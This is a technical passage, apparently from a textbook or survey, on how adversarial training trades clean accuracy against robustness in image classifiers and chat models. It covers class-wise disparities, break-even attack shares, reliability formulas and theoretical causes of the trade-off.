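The loss of clean accuracy also varies by class within a single test set. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with and without PGD and compared the errors by class. Without adversarial training, cats and dogs were the hardest classes, and cars and ships were the easiest.

| Class | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, PGD training | Increase (points) | Robust error, PGD training |
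|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy the most on cats and also gives them the least robustness. The network's robust accuracy is 17.3% on cats and 65.7% on cars. Conditional robustness is also lower for cats, at 27% compared with 70% for cars, so their lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap in robust accuracy.

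Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes under standard training negligible, but this is an overstatement, since the error rate on cats in their table is six times the rate on cars. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) more accurately says that normally trained networks also treat classes unequally and that adversarial training tends to increase the inequality. Adversarial training roughly triples the error rate on both cats and cars, but users encounter many more additional errors on cats because that rate was higher to begin with.

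Later tests gave similar results. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), PGD training lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10.5 points, from 94.57% to 84.03%, and accuracy on the worst class by 22.4 points, from 86.30% to 63.90%. Under AutoAttack, the network was 46.44% accurate on average and 16.80% accurate on its worst class. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 21.78% on average and 2.30% in the worst tenth of the classes.

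Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, found a similar pattern across 17 published CIFAR-10 models. They calculated a guaranteed safety margin for each class instead of running attacks. "Cat" had the smallest margin in 76% of the models, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the images than from any one training method. More robust models also tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. This last result is weaker than it looks, because the gap is a difference between margins and would double if every class's margin doubled.

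### Why hard classes lose more

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves, one wider than the other. The wide class is harder because more of its inputs fall close to the other class. In a one-dimensional example, the easy class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier only has to choose a threshold and assign every input above it to the hard class.

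If both classes are equally common, the threshold with the fewest clean errors is −0.78. It misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class. If an attacker can move any input by up to 1, the worst attack moves every input towards the other class, so the best robust threshold is the one that would be best if the centres were at −2 and 2. This is −0.34, which is closer to the hard class. On unaltered inputs, it misclassifies 0.4% of the easy class and 4.7% of the hard class. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, but the hard class's error rises by more than half.

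This explains why some classes lose more accuracy than others, but not why all of them lose some. In the model, accuracy on the easy class improves, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell even for cars and ships. A real network also loses accuracy on all classes for other reasons, such as no longer using useful features that an attacker can easily change.

A class can also suffer because it is rare in the training data. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal width, one class $R$ times as common as the other. The classifier that makes the fewest errors weighs the evidence in the input against how common each class is. An attacker can weaken the evidence but can't change how common the classes are, so a robust classifier favours the common class more.

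In one example, the common class is about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one, and each input has four strong features and 48 weak ones. The best standard classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The best robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, because the attacker can reverse them. It still misclassifies less than 0.1% of the common class, but half of the rare class. Since the rare class makes up only 12% of inputs, the overall error is 6%, which would look acceptable in exchange for robustness.

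### How the operational profile changes the damage

To find the change in clean error for a particular use, an assessor can weight each class's increase by its share of the operational profile, as in the calculation of pmi. Take a system that meets only cats and cars, with the error rates that Xu and colleagues measured:

| Cats among inputs | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, PGD training | Increase (points) | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
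|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 6.2 | 60.9% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 20.5% | 13.9 | 41.5% |
| 90% | 10.4% | 31.9% | 21.6 | 22.1% |

The same two networks appear in every row. Where cars dominate, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 6.2 points and gives 60.9% robust accuracy. Where cats dominate, it lowers clean accuracy by more than three times as much and gives about a third of the robust accuracy. The calculation assumes that the cats and cars seen in deployment are as hard to classify as those in the test set. If cats are also photographed in worse light, the assessor needs error rates measured in that light.

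An assessor who uses the product should also weight each class's conditional robustness by its share of the correctly classified inputs, because conditional robustness describes only those inputs. With equal numbers of cats and cars, clean accuracy is 79.6%, and the plain average of the two conditional robustness figures is 48.3%. Multiplying them gives 38.4%, but the true robust accuracy is 41.5%. The plain average gives cars too little weight, since more of the correctly classified inputs are cars. It is simpler to calculate robust accuracy for each class and weight the results by the profile.

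Developers can reduce the disparity by training a small network to imitate a larger robust one, with more definite target probabilities for hard classes than for easy ones. In the 2025 paper on soft labels, this raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 25.5% to 31.0% compared with RSLAD, a similar method that treats all classes alike. Average robust accuracy fell by one point and clean accuracy hardly changed, so the trade is a good one for a system that often encounters cats.

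Training can improve robustness on hard classes without reducing it on easy ones. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (the four vehicles and horses) and five hard ones, all animals. Its method limits how strongly the network fits hard examples, and it improved robustness in both groups.

### Adversarial training for the sake of clean accuracy

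Some developers use adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. The image-training method AdvProp does this by changing how a network normalises its internal signals. Many image networks rescale these signals using the mean and variance of each batch of training images. Adversarial images produce different signals from unaltered ones, so a single set of statistics for both fits neither well. AdvProp keeps separate statistics for each kind of image, so the network can learn from adversarial images without their statistics affecting how it processes unaltered ones. Nearly all the other weights are shared, and after training the network uses only the statistics for unaltered images.

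AdvProp raised clean accuracy, so training on adversarial images doesn't have to lower it. But this result concerns generalisation, the first factor of the product. A developer who needs a network trained this way to resist attacks still has to measure its robust accuracy separately.

FreeLB applied a similar idea to an earlier generation of language models. Text consists of separate units, so an attacker can't change a word by 3%, as they could a pixel. But a language model converts each unit into an embedding, a list of numbers, and FreeLB makes small adversarial changes to those numbers during training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that this improves generalisation in most scenarios, and attributes the improvement to smoother decision boundaries, which are less sensitive to changes in the input.

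A perturbed embedding usually does not correspond to any real word, so robustness to small changes in embeddings is weak evidence that a model will handle misspellings, paraphrases or deliberately misleading text. As with AdvProp, the demonstrated benefit is better generalisation, and robustness to realistic changes has to be tested separately.

### Chat models and harmful requests

In chat models, developers usually use adversarial training instead to make the model refuse harmful requests even when someone disguises them. They search for altered prompts, or changes to the model's internal signals, that would lead it to comply, and train it to refuse in those cases. To judge the result, they need to measure at least how often the model refuses disguised harmful requests, how well it performs ordinary tasks, and how often it refuses harmless requests.

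Conditional robustness has to describe the same inputs as accuracy, so general ability and resistance to attack can't serve as the two factors of the product if they are measured on different inputs. For example, an ability test might contain mathematics problems, while an attack test contains requests for help with crimes. If a model solves 80% of the problems and resists 90% of the attacks, multiplying the two gives 72%, which isn't the probability of any outcome on either test.

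The product does work within the harmful requests alone. Let $a$ be the share that the model refuses when people ask plainly, and $c$ the share of those that it still refuses when they disguise the request. Then $ac$ is its robust accuracy on harmful requests, as long as the attacker may also ask plainly. For harmless requests, what counts is whether the model answers and whether the answer is good. With $h$ as the share of harmful requests in the operational profile, $w$ as the rate of wrongful refusals and $g$ as the share of good answers when the model does answer, the whole is

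$$\text{reliability}=(1-h)(1-w)\,g+h\,a\,c.$$

This assumes that someone disguises every harmful request. Suppose adversarial training raises $ac$ from 50% to 95%, but also raises the wrongful refusal rate $w$ from 1% to 5% and lowers $g$ from 90% to 89%. If 1% of requests are harmful, reliability falls from 88.7% to 84.7%, because the small losses affect 99 times as many requests. An evaluator who didn't measure $w$ would miss most of this fall. A model that refuses everything resists every attack, just as the classifier that always answers "dogs" withstands every perturbation.

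The comparison with image classifiers also has limits. Image researchers can choose a radius within which the true label almost never changes, but text has no such radius. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and the same question about dangerous household chemicals may come from a careful parent or from someone with bad intentions. Evaluators therefore have to decide case by case whether an altered prompt still means the same thing, and people may disagree about the correct response even to the original.

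Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker may also succeed by repeating a request that has failed. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. The model would then resist 98% of single attempts, but only 36% of attackers who try 50 times. A resistance figure therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts, much as robust accuracy needs a norm and a radius.

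Finally, the formula counts every failure equally. Wrongly refusing a cooking question wastes a minute, while giving detailed help with a serious crime could lead to deaths. A fall in reliability from 88.7% to 84.7% might therefore be well worth accepting, but the developer has to justify it by the harm it prevents.

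## Deciding whether adversarial training raises reliability for a given use

Few researchers have measured reliability itself before and after adversarial training. Dong and colleagues did so for four systems by estimating pmi for a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each.

| System | Performance on unaltered test images, standard → adversarial training | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
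| MNIST | Error 2.35% → 2.12% | 0.000474 → 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10 | Error 8.54% → 16.28% | 0.3152 → 0.0968 |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | Average precision 0.917 → 0.854 | Fell |
| Ground robot reading traffic signs | Average precision 0.988 → 0.801 | May have risen |

Dong and colleagues plot pmi for the two vehicles but don't give the values. They count the underwater vehicle as a success but warn that the ground robot's loss of accuracy may have reduced its reliability.

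On MNIST, adversarial training involved no trade-off, because the error on unaltered images also fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, that error nearly doubled, but pmi still fell by more than two thirds. The ground robot lost 19% of its average precision, compared with 7% for the underwater vehicle. The ground robot's average precision hardly changed on the cross sign but dropped from 0.990 to 0.520 on the one-way sign.

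The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has an estimated reliability of 90.3%, although it labels only 83.7% of unaltered test images correctly. If the estimate used only new images, noise would have to correct at least 40% of the network's wrong answers to produce that figure. More likely, the estimate includes training images. For MNIST, Dong and colleagues sampled 70,000 norm balls, which matches the number of images in the whole dataset, including 60,000 training images. The CIFAR-10 network gets only 0.13% of its training images wrong, so including them would make adversarial training look better than it is.

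### The ratio rule

Write $a_0$ and $c_0$ for the clean accuracy and conditional robustness of the standard network, and $a_1$ and $c_1$ for those of the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raises the product when

$$a_1c_1>a_0c_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{c_1}{c_0}>\frac{a_0}{a_1}.$$

Adversarial training raises reliability only if it increases conditional robustness by a larger factor than it reduces accuracy. In PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PGD training lowers the clean accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 94.85% to 83.83%, a factor of 1.13. Reliability therefore improves only if conditional robustness rises by more than 13% of its original value.

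Robustness can't always rise enough to offset the loss of accuracy, because it can't exceed 100%. If the standard network already keeps more than $a_1/a_0$ of its correct answers under the expected perturbations, adversarial training lowers reliability however robust the new network is. In this example the limit is 83.83/94.85, or 88.4%. A developer can check this before measuring the adversarially trained network's robustness.

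Average precision only approximates accuracy, but using it as accuracy gives a limit of roughly 81% for the ground robot, 93% for the underwater vehicle, and 53% for the one-way sign alone. If the standard detector still recognised that sign in more than about half of the disturbed images, adversarial training could only have made detection of the sign less reliable.

### How strong the noise has to be

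Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy and probabilistic robustness separately, but the two can be multiplied because they measure robustness only on inputs the model initially gets right. The product is close to what Zhao and colleagues call a "naive" version of their assessment, which averages the success rate around each test image and assumes that the test set matches operational use.

These are the products for the small CIFAR-10 network when every image receives uniform noise:

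| Noise radius | Standard training | PGD training | Uniform-noise training | Gaussian-noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% |
| 0.08 | 72.3% | 82.1% | 85.6% | 89.8% |
| 0.10 | 58.5% | 81.0% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| 0.12 | 44.6% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 79.6% |

At a radius of 0.03, roughly the usual 8/255, PGD training lowers reliability by nine points. The standard network keeps 97.64% of its correct answers at that radius, well above the limit of 88.4%. At 0.12 it keeps only 47.07%, and PGD training raises reliability by 35 points. The PGD-trained network becomes the more reliable of the two somewhere between 0.03 and 0.08.

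The products leave out wrong answers that noise corrects, but these can't plausibly change which network ranks higher. At 0.03, noise would have to correct more than half of the PGD network's mistakes for that network to catch up, even though noise changes fewer than one in 250 of its correct answers. At 0.12, the standard network would still be about 30 points behind even if noise corrected all its mistakes.

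PRBench uses only test images here, so we can also use it to check Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result. At the radius they used, 0.1, PGD training raises the product by 22.5 points in PRBench, compared with their estimate of 21.8 points. The networks differ and the close match is partly luck, but the gain at this radius appears to be real.

Even when PGD training beats the standard network, another method may do better with less compute. Training on Gaussian noise gives a higher product than PGD training at the first three radii and practically the same product at 0.12. PGD training does better when the test noise is itself Gaussian and strong, scoring 76.7% against 65.8% at a nominal radius of 0.12. For a developer who expects noise but no attackers, these results support PGD training only when the noise is very strong.

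The reversal also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues tested five vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, which had been trained on other images before CIFAR-10. Two of them do better with standard training even at 0.12. For the largest, ViT-L, the product is 86.7% with standard training and 85.6% with PGD training. With standard training, ViT-L keeps 88.07% of its correct answers under noise at that radius, much more than the small network does. This leaves less for adversarial training to improve.

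### How common attacks have to be

If an attacker alters every input, the decision is easy. In PRBench the standard network scores 0% under AutoAttack and the PGD network 46.34%. Most systems receive a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. Let $s$ be the share of inputs that are attacked, $a$ clean accuracy and $r$ robust accuracy. Then

$$\text{reliability}=(1-s)\,a+s\,r.$$

Adversarial training loses $a_0-a_1$ on each ordinary input and gains $r_1-r_0$ on each attacked one. The two balance when $s(r_1-r_0)=(1-s)(a_0-a_1)$, which gives the break-even share:

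$$s^*=\frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}.$$

For the PGD network, the break-even share of altered inputs is 11.02/(11.02 + 46.34), or about 19%. At that share, it and the standard network both have a reliability of 76.6%. If attackers alter fewer than 19% of inputs, the standard network is more reliable.

The same formula works for noise. If some inputs have noise of radius 0.12 and the rest are unaltered, PGD training raises reliability only when at least 24% of inputs are noisy. The previous table assumed that all of them were noisy.

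The choice of adversarial training method changes the break-even share considerably:

| Training method | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PGD | 7.30 | 44.77 | 14% |
| TRADES | 11.51 | 48.99 | 19% |
| PGD | 11.02 | 46.34 | 19% |
| ALP | 20.87 | 48.41 | 30% |

KL-PGD has the lowest robust accuracy of the four, but it is the most reliable when fewer than about half of all inputs are attacked. Above that share, TRADES is more reliable than KL-PGD.

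Large modern networks need far fewer attacks to justify adversarial training. The network that led the RobustBench CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Compared with the 94.78% standard network that the leaderboard lists, its break-even share is only 1.5%. But Bunzel puts the best standard CIFAR-10 model at 99.5%, and against that one the share is 7.3%. With Bunzel's averages for ImageNet, it is 15% against standard networks of the same architecture and 28% against the best standard model. (These figures take the standard models' robust accuracy to be zero.)

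Robotics gives the least favourable results. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) reports that adversarial training caused undesired side-effects in how vision-based robots behaved, and that the strictness of the robustness requirement mattered most. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested newer training methods on autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods helped a little, but the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. If both are in percentage points and the loss is ten times the gain, the break-even share of attacked inputs is 10/11, or about 91%.

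### What the break-even share leaves out

The formula treats the share of attacked inputs as fixed, but people attack more often when attacks work. Suppose attackers alter 30% of inputs to a standard network but only 10% of inputs to the PGD network. Reliability is then 66.4% for the standard network and 80.1% for the PGD network. An assessor who assumed a share of 10% for both would have chosen the standard network.

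Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, studied this kind of opponent, who modifies malicious inputs to evade a detector. Detectors became much less effective unless they were retrained on evasive examples. Retraining made them much more robust without significantly reducing overall accuracy. Adversarial training suits such detectors much better than it suits a robot's camera, because attacks are common and the loss of accuracy can be small.

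Repeated attempts weaken the case for using the robust network, as they do for chat models. An attacker with three independent tries gets past the PGD network 90% of the time.

Real attackers may also be weaker than AutoAttack, which can use the network's gradients. If the attacks a system faces left the standard network with 40% accuracy and the PGD network with 70%, the gain would be 30 points and the break-even share would rise to 27%.

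**Errors have unequal costs.** Let $k$ be the cost of an error on an attacked input divided by the cost of an error on an ordinary one. The gain then counts $k$ times:

$$s^*=\frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+k(r_1-r_0)}.$$

If a successful attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the PGD network's break-even share falls from 19% to 2.3%. A face-recognition lock might be such a case, since an impostor who gets in does more harm than an owner who has to try again. The share rises to 70% if an ordinary mistake does ten times as much damage as a successful attack, as with a delivery robot that can run into people but that nobody has a motive to attack.

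Adversarial training can also reduce performance more on some classes than on others. The ground robot's average precision on the one-way sign fell by nearly half, which a single value of $k$ would not show.

**The profile is uncertain.** Before release, developers rarely know how often people will attack a system, but they can calculate the change in reliability at both ends of a plausible range. If attacks make up between 5% and 40% of inputs, PGD training would lose 8.2 points of reliability at the low end and gain 11.9 at the high end, compared with standard training. KL-PGD would lose 4.7 and gain 13.5. Because KL-PGD does better than plain PGD at both ends, the developer can reject plain PGD without knowing the true share. The choice between KL-PGD and standard training still depends on how likely the low end is.

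### One number or two

Bunzel deliberately doesn't combine the loss of clean accuracy and the robust accuracy into one score, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions and a single number would lose information. Bunzel compares a two-point loss of clean accuracy to an acceptable insurance premium against attacks, while a ten-point loss may make a model unusable in production.

This is right for published results, because readers who know both accuracies can calculate reliability for any share of attacked inputs. But a developer who has to choose one network must weigh the two accuracies, and the break-even share at least makes the weighting explicit. A gain of 46.34 points in robust accuracy outweighs Bunzel's two-point loss in clean accuracy when attackers alter more than 4% of inputs, and the ten-point loss when they alter more than 18%.

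PRBench's composite score shows the problem with weights that aren't chosen for a particular use. Zhang and colleagues weight seven measures equally, and adversarial training scores highest. Three of the seven measure robustness and only one measures clean accuracy. They also rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, which can exaggerate small differences. They acknowledge that the weights should depend on the task, with more for adversarial robustness in safety-critical systems and more for clean accuracy in consumer products. That distinction is still too simple for the robots, which are safety-critical but may need accuracy most.

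### How reliable is reliable enough

A network can be more reliable than the alternative and still not be reliable enough to use. Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is wrong about one time in ten, even by their favourable estimate.

The pmi required of the classifier depends on how often the whole system can be allowed to have an accident. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, is used to calculate one limit from the other. Suppose an underwater vehicle hits a pipeline only if the classifier mislabels it and the sonar also fails, which happens independently 1% of the time. If the operator tolerates one collision per thousand approaches, the classifier's pmi can be as high as 0.1. Without the sonar, the limit would be 0.001. Adding a backup sensor may therefore improve safety more than any change of training method.

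There is no agreed way to set an accident limit for systems that learn. Dong and colleagues point to principles such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They think average human performance is a promising benchmark for many systems, but the data on human divers needed to apply it to underwater inspection may not exist.

### The order of checks before deployment

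The cheap checks come first, because several of them can settle the question before anyone runs a strong attack.

1. Decide which errors matter and how much each costs, and set the highest acceptable pmi.
2. Estimate the operational profile: how common each class is, how strong the noise is, and a range for the share of attacked inputs.
3. Choose the best standard network that you could deploy instead. Measure the clean accuracy of both networks on images that neither has trained on, weighted by the profile.
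4. Measure how many correct answers the standard network keeps under realistic noise. If it keeps more than $a_1/a_0$ of them, adversarial training can't pay through resistance to noise, and only attacks could justify it.
5. If noise is still a problem, compare the adversarially trained network with one trained on noise.
6. If attacks are plausible, run the same strong attack on both networks, calculate the break-even share with the costs from step 1, and compare it with the range from step 2.
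7. Repeat the comparison for each important class. A loss like that on the one-way sign can rule out a network whose average looks acceptable.
8. Run the whole system with the chosen network, in simulation and then in the real environment, since the robot studies found harm in behaviour that accuracy on images alone doesn't reveal.
9. Estimate pmi with a confidence bound and compare the bound with the limit from step 1.

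If the network fails the last check, developers can follow the cycle of retraining and reassessment that Zhao and colleagues outlined. Each new assessment needs images that the developers haven't used for retraining or for choosing between networks. Otherwise, the estimate of pmi will be too low.

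## Finding out why accuracy fell

When adversarial training has lowered a network's clean accuracy too much, the right response depends on the cause. More data can help if the training set is too small, but not if the problem is that any attacker can reverse useful features. Researchers have proposed at least six causes, and several may affect the same network. They disagree about whether the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "inherent", which usually means it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training.

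### A network that is too simple

Preetum Nakkiran argued in 2019 that accuracy falls because a robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary than one that is merely accurate. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarises the argument as a conflict between robust training and simplicity, in which accuracy falls because the available classifiers aren't complex enough.

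A developer can check this by measuring accuracy on the training images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, give these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | not given | 100% |
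| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

The adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, even under attack, so it had enough capacity for its training set. It lost accuracy only on new images. This result doesn't fully answer Nakkiran, because fitting 50,000 images takes less capacity than classifying correctly in the neighbourhood of every possible image. But if a network still fails on attacked training images after long training, it may well be too small. The small PGD network in PRBench classified only 74.5% of its training images correctly under attack.

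### Useful but fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each input has one sturdy feature and $d$ fragile ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

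Let $p$ be 0.95, so that the sturdy feature gives the right label 95% of the time. A single fragile feature is almost pure noise, but with $\eta$ = 0.03, the average of 10,000 of them has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.01. The average's sign is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can shift the mean of every fragile feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The sturdy feature hardly changes, because 0.06 is small compared with 1.

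Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p$ = 0.95 and $\delta$ = 0.01, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The limit exists because an attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input of the other class. On 5% of ordinary inputs, the sturdy feature is wrong and contradicts the fragile ones. A classifier with an error rate of at most 1% can follow the sturdy feature on at most a fifth of these inputs (0.01/0.05). After an attack, the 95% of inputs whose sturdy feature is right show the same kind of contradiction, and nothing distinguishes them from ordinary inputs of the other class. The classifier can therefore follow the sturdy feature on at most a fifth of them too, and 95% × 1/5 = 19%. (The remaining 5% look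 entirely like the other class once attacked, and a classifier that tried to get them right would do worse overall.)

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature scores 95% on both measures, so robustness in this task lowers clean accuracy by almost five points. More data can't help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier.

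In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image networks rely on fragile features too. They built one training set that kept only robust features, and standard training on it produced a fairly robust network. In a second set, only the fragile features matched the labels. Its images were adversarial examples labelled with the class the attack aimed for, so a picture that people see as a dog might be labelled "cat". A network trained on these pictures still classified ordinary test images well, so the fragile features must carry real information about the class.

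Later work questions how useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) followed the same procedure and tested the patterns in other kinds of learning. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), they did poorly when networks learned without labels or moved to a new task. The same paper reports Nakkiran's reply that some adversarial examples are simply "bugs", caused by limited data, overfitting or wrong labels. Philosophers have also asked whether patterns that people can't see are real properties of the world. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that people may miss them only because human perception is less acute.

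These objections matter less for clean accuracy. If a pattern predicts the label of new photographs, a network that stops using it will lose accuracy, even if the pattern is useful for nothing else.

A developer can repeat the experiment with deliberately mismatched labels. If a new network trained on those labels does well on ordinary images, the data contain useful fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues did a simpler test on MNIST. They trained linear classifiers without adversarial training, and the classifiers were robust when they used only pixels that correlated well with the label. As the researchers added pixels with weaker correlations, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

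### Too little data

Learning to be robust can take many more examples than learning to be accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres. There, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but for robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, every learning algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, apart from a logarithmic factor.

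Suppose each input has 3,072 values, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier that uses a single example from the first class as its weights labels nearly every new input correctly, because the weak signals in the 3,072 values add up. But most of each weight is noise, which gives an attacker extra influence over the score. If the attacker can change each value by 0.5, robust accuracy is only about 6%. Using the average of nine examples as the weights cuts their noise to a third and raises robust accuracy against the same attack to nearly 100%.

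The result doesn't hold for all data. Schmidt and colleagues found that if every value is either −1 or 1, rounding removes small perturbations, so robustness doesn't require extra examples. This may be why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy is low but not why clean accuracy falls, so Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a task in which a shortage of data makes adversarial training harm clean performance. The task is to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$, where $y$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number, which makes the true relationship a staircase. Most inputs are already whole numbers, so a straight line gives nearly the same answers as the staircase.

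Standard training on 40 examples finds the line and predicts well. Adversarial training also requires the same answer slightly to the left and right of each example, so it has to fit a step there. With 40 examples, the resulting staircase predicts new inputs poorly. With 25,000, the training set covers every step, and adversarial training predicts better than standard training. The true staircase is both accurate and robust, so the drop in accuracy can't come from a conflict between the two goals. The loss function has no false minima, so the drop can't come from training getting stuck either.

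*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that even correctly labelled extra examples can do harm. Suppose the true coefficients of two features are 1 and 0, the existing data give no information about either, and the training method chooses the smallest coefficients that fit. It sets both to 0. Adding an example in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 1 forces the coefficients to sum to 1. The method then sets both to 0.5, so the second coefficient, which was correct, becomes wrong.

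If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The error rises even though the example was correct, because the method gave half the weight to an irrelevant feature that varies a lot. Enough further examples would fix this by determining both coefficients.

The evidence from real images is mixed. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on subsets of the data, the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that it would vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave lower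 clean error than standard training. They attributed the difference between their result and that of Tsipras and colleagues to a better choice of initial weights.

Both trends can occur. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for small perturbations, the gap can first grow with more data and then shrink to zero. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also argues that more data can widen it. A widening gap therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of data, but a modest increase in data may not help.

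Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, examined what kind of error adversarial training adds. They trained networks on different parts of the training set and split the squared error on test images in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\|y-f_T(x)\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

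Here $f_T$ is the network trained on sample $T$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over samples. Variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and bias is the error that remains after averaging them.

As the training radius grew, bias rose steadily and made up most of the error. Variance peaked at about the radius where the network could no longer fit all its attacked training images, then fell. That fall counts against a popular picture of adversarial training, in which the decision boundary becomes jagged as it winds between small boxes around the training points. Each sample of training data would then produce a different jagged boundary, so variance should keep rising with the radius. Yu and colleagues observed this continued rise in two dimensions, but not in 20.

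Bias can be high when data is scarce. In the regression example, every network trained on those two examples would make the same mistake, so averaging their predictions would not remove it. Yu and colleagues also found that adding unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance. Early stopping reduced variance but slightly raised bias, and widening the network beyond a certain point hardly reduced bias.

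To test for a shortage of data, a developer can train networks with and without adversarial training on a quarter, half and all of the images. If the gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds shrinks when the data grows from half to all of the images, more data will probably help. The developer can also average the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. If the average is nearly as inaccurate as each network alone, the error is mostly bias, and steps that reduce only variance won't recover much accuracy.

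### A radius too large for the classes

If a perturbation can turn an image of one class into an image of another, robustness to that perturbation is the wrong goal. Min and colleagues proved that when perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, a trade-off remains even with infinite data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves a related result for training sets in which the classes differ by less than the perturbation radius on some hard examples. As the number of hard examples grows, both clean and robust accuracy fall on the easier ones. On the hard examples, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls.

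In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether the usual perturbation radii are too large. They calculated the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Perturbation radius | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by radius |
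|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

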